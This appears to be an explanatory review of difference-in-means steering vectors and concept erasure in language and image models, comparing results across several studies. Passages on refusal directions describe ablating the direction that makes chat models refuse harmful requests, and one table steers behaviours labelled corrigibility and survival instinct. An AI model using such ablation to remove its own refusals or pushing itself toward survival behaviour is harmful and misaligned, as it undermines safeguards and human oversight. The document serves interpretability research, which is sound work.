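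The researchers tested this on hospital chest X-rays by erasing the presence of a tube from an image model's output. Among patients with the same diagnosis, LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting a tube only from 0.87 to 0.77. It did more harm to the intended use, detecting collapsed lungs, where a linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.73. The researchers also tried subtracting the mean difference using each patient's label, as Oracle LEACE does. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with the unedited data, depending on the image model.

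Their remedy is to apply LEACE to the mean differences within each diagnosis instead of the overall difference. A linear classifier then reached 0.87 for collapsed lungs, and tubes were no easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than after ordinary LEACE. But the overall class means are no longer equal, so the concept is not linearly erased across the whole dataset.

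## How well the direction steers models, and where it fails

Belrose wrote the post to explain an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark tried to make LLaMA-2 treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. The prompt contained two Spanish–English translations, one labeled TRUE and one FALSE, and a third for the model to label. The researchers added a truth direction to the model's activations at the end of the third translation, or subtracted it from them. They had computed the direction from statements on other subjects, such as cities, so the experiment also tested whether it worked on unfamiliar material.

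The normalised effect is based on the probability that the model gives to "TRUE" minus the probability it gives to "FALSE". It is the change that the edit causes in this difference, divided by the gap between true and false statements in the unedited model. Suppose the difference averages 0.4 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. An edit that moves the average for false statements to −0.1 covers half of the gap, so its effect is 0.5. An effect of 0 means that the edit did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the edited model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as the unedited model labels true ones.

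| Source of the direction | Model size | False to true: δ | False to true: logistic regression | True to false: δ | True to false: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 13B | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| City statements | 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| City statements and their negations | 13B | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| City statements and their negations | 70B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
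| Likely and unlikely text | 13B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 70B | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

These figures come from Marks and Tegmark's revised paper, which followed Belrose's post. In the 13B model, δ performs best by a wide margin. In the 70B model, its lead on city statements almost disappears, and logistic regression is better at making the model treat true statements as false. This is consistent with the theorem, because a classifier's direction can outperform δ in a model whose own score resembles the classifier.

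The theorem compares directions of equal length, but this experiment did not. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, one step took the average false statement to the average true one. For δ, that step is δ itself. For logistic regression, it is the part of δ that lies along the classifier's direction, which is shorter. Even so, both steps would raise the model's score for truth by the same amount if that score used exactly the classifier's weights. The large gap in the 13B model therefore suggests that its score used quite different weights, though a longer step along the classifier's direction might have worked better.

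The strangest results are in the bottom two rows, which use text that is neither true nor false and ends in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance at recognising truth in some datasets. Yet adding the δ from this text had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, nearly as much as the δ from city statements. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the test material explains this, since truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish translations. Pushing the model towards "plausible" might therefore be enough to make it answer "TRUE". Another possible explanation follows from Theorem 1. If the model's truth score is higher on average for likely text, adding this δ must raise it. On either explanation, a direction for one concept changed the model's answers about another, a lack of specificity that the theorem does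 not rule out.

### An average-case argument for the same vector

Many steering datasets consist of paired examples. In contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, each pair is one multiple-choice question with two answers filled in. One question might offer the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. To find a direction for short-sightedness, a researcher appends the letter for "now" to one copy and the letter for "after a week" to the other, records the activation at each letter, and subtracts. Averaging the results over many questions gives δ, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

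Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, ask which single vector v, added to the activations for the unwanted answers, brings them closest to those for the wanted ones. They measure closeness by the average squared distance between each shifted activation and its partner. This average equals the variance of the pairs' differences plus ‖v − δ‖², where δ is the mean difference. The variance doesn't depend on v, so the average is smallest when v = δ.

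The four points from the first example show this when (0, 0) is paired with (2, 1) and (2, 2) with (4, 1). The differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and adding their mean, δ = (2, 0), leaves each shifted point at a squared distance of 1 from its partner. Adding (2, 1) instead would match the first pair exactly but leave a squared distance of 4 in the second, for an average of 2.

Im and Li's result is about how close edited activations land to real examples on average. It therefore fixes both the length and the direction of the step, and it needs no assumption about how later layers use the activation. But it does not show how much the model's behaviour will change. Belrose's theorem is about the change in the model's score and covers the least favourable score that the assumptions allow, but it does not fix the length of the step. The two results complement each other. If the model's score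 is linear, adding δ to the examples without the concept makes their average score equal to that of the examples with it, whatever the weights are.

Im and Li also compared steering methods on seven behaviours in a 7B LLaMA chat model. The table gives the average probability of the target answer for three of them. The last column uses the first principal component of the pairs' differences, the direction in which those differences vary most.

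| Behaviour | δ | Classifier's direction | Principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.5% | 79.2% | 64.5% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 85.7% | 79.5% | 64.3% |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 43.1% | 54.5% |

δ had the highest average probability on all seven. However, the comparison mixes direction with length. Im and Li left δ at its natural length, scaled the principal components to length 1, and scaled the classifier's vector to the standard deviation of the activations along it. They then chose the best multiplier for each method from the same six values, between 0.5 and 3. Some of the rival vectors may simply have been too short, so the results are weaker evidence about direction than they appear.

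### The recipe without the theorem

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) credit Belrose's post with the difference-in-means method but don't use its worst-case optimality result. They call the method the most established way to construct steering vectors, and say the vector points in the direction that "maximally separates" the two classes.

Projecting the activations onto a line along δ puts the class means as far apart as possible. But how well a classifier can tell the classes apart depends on the distance between the means relative to the spread within each class, and another direction can do better on that measure. In the earlier example of two normally distributed classes, the means are 2 apart along δ and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Along Fisher's direction, the means are only 1.56 apart, but the standard deviation falls to 0.47, so the classes overlap much less.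 Belrose's theorem is about the effect of an edit on an unknown score, not about either kind of separation.

### Eleven refusal directions with similar effects

In one of the best-known applications, Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single difference-in-means direction in each of 13 open chat models largely determined whether the model refused harmful requests.

Models also refuse for other reasons, such as missing information or a task they cannot perform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate δ for each of 11 sets of prompts that covered these cases. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and some pairs were close to a right angle.

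The researchers then added each direction in three models and tested them on 200 prompts, 100 that the models should refuse and 100 harmless ones. They had chosen the prompts so that each unedited model refused half of each group. With any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse, but also at least 93% of the harmless ones. The style of its refusals depended on the direction. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, while directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

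This is close to what the theorem would predict if a model had one linear score for refusing. If a set's prompts score higher on average than the harmless prompts, adding that set's δ must raise the score, even if the δs for different sets point in quite different directions. An additive edit also raises the score by the same amount for every prompt, so it cannot make the model better at telling which prompts to refuse.

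This similarity has limits. At steering strengths where a model refuses nearly everything, all directions look alike. In Qwen-7B, the direction from incomplete requests left refusals almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%. Ablation was also less uniform. After Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, about 30–50% of refusals in the non-safety categories remained, because ablating one direction doesn't remove whatever else the model uses to refuse.

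### Good at detecting, weaker at steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of steering methods. It tested two sizes of Gemma-2 at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer and 144 training examples per concept. Each method had to recognise text that contained a concept (detection) and make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions (steering). Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

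| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| δ | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

δ and the linear probe detected concepts about equally well, but δ steered more than twice as well. Wu and colleagues scaled both directions to length 1 and then chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept, so length is a less likely explanation here than in Im and Li's comparison. The result supports the distinction between reading a concept and changing it.

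Prompting and finetuning did far better than δ, but this does not contradict the theorem, which only ranks vectors to add. ReFT-r1 is a closer comparison because, like δ, it adds a multiple of one direction. It learns that direction partly by making the model more likely to produce the example answers, so it uses information about how the model responds to the edit, which the researcher in Belrose's theorem doesn't have. Another vector, trained only to make those answers more likely, also used this information but scored just 0.026.

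The benchmark departs from the theorem's assumptions in two ways. First, the theorem covers only one score, but the benchmark also measures fluency and relevance to the instruction, and relevance fell with stronger steering for every method. Second, the theorem assumes a linear score, which would keep rising with steering strength, but in the earlier layers the concept rating rose and then fell.

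The training data may also have made δ less effective at steering. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, and Gemma wrote the ones without it. Any average difference between the two models' writing is therefore part of δ, as topic was in the experiment by Xenos and colleagues. Adding δ may have pushed Gemma towards GPT-4o-mini's style as well as towards the concept.

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the low steering scores reported for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large collection. Someone then has to label each direction with what it represents. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels had caused the low scores, so they matched directions to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer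 sites. With labels from several of these sites, the autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting.

The scores are not directly comparable with δ's 0.239, because the concepts changed too. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because the labels were simpler. The reply weakens the original finding that δ beats sparse autoencoders, but we would need to test δ on the same concepts to know which method is better.

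### When steering has the opposite effect

Steering can work on average and still fail on many inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive activation addition on the 7B LLaMA-2 chat model in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, with 250 questions to compute each δ and 500 to test it. For about a third of the test questions, adding δ made the target answer less likely relative to the alternative. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

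Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), used the same datasets and found features of the training data that predict these reversals. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the individual differences averaged to form δ pointed in similar directions, as measured by their average cosine similarity to δ. How well the two classes separated along δ was also predictive. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversals, because for most datasets the vector from about 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs.

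The theorem doesn't account for this kind of disagreement because it depends only on the class means. In the four-point example, the pairs' differences were (2, 1) and (2, −1), each with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to δ. If we swap the partners, the differences become (4, 1) and (0, −1), with similarities of 0.97 and 0. δ is (2, 0) in both cases, so the theorem's result is the same.

If the tested quantity were a fixed linear score, adding δ would change it by the same amount for every question, however much the pairs disagreed. The reversals, where it rises for some questions and falls for others, therefore lie outside the theorem's assumptions. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across datasets in one model.

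The answer format could also produce reversals, because the target answer is "A" for some questions and "B" for others. If the letter strongly affects the activation, the pairs' differences will point in opposite directions for the two targets. Averaging would cancel most of the letter's effect, but might leave a slight preference for whichever letter is the target more often. Adding δ would then help on questions with that target and hurt on the others. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain both the disagreement and the reversals even if the model scored the letters linearly.

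Braun and colleagues also computed δ from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average. As with refusal, many different directions can raise the same score, so good steering results are weak evidence that a vector matches the direction the model uses.

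### A learned direction in an image model

δ lost clearly in a test by Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. The researchers steered such a model towards a chosen kind of image by editing its activations during those steps. Their method trains a nonlinear classifier to distinguish the target class from other images, and then steers along the directions to which the classifier's predictions are most sensitive.

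One test compared the learned direction with δ, in the variant that subtracts the overall mean, on a single class from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The class was the kuvasz, a breed of large, light-coloured dog. An image classifier recognised a kuvasz in 6.2% of the images made with δ and 30.5% of those made with the learned direction. Many of the images made with δ showed dogs standing in similar poses.

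Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In a simplified model where both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, their method finds the direction (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹δ, where σ² measures the noise in the image. This direction is close to Fisher's when there is little noise and approaches δ as the noise grows. They learned the direction from images with relatively little noise, so its success would make sense if the network detects the class much as a good classifier does, which is the case where the theorem allows Fisher's direction to beat δ.

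The experiment also goes beyond the theorem's assumptions, because the final image depends on repeated edits and many nonlinear layers. It is limited evidence against δ in any case, because the rival method's developers chose the class and reported no scores for δ on the other three ImageNet classes in their main experiments. The chosen class was the hardest of the four, and their own method reached 83% to 98% on the others.
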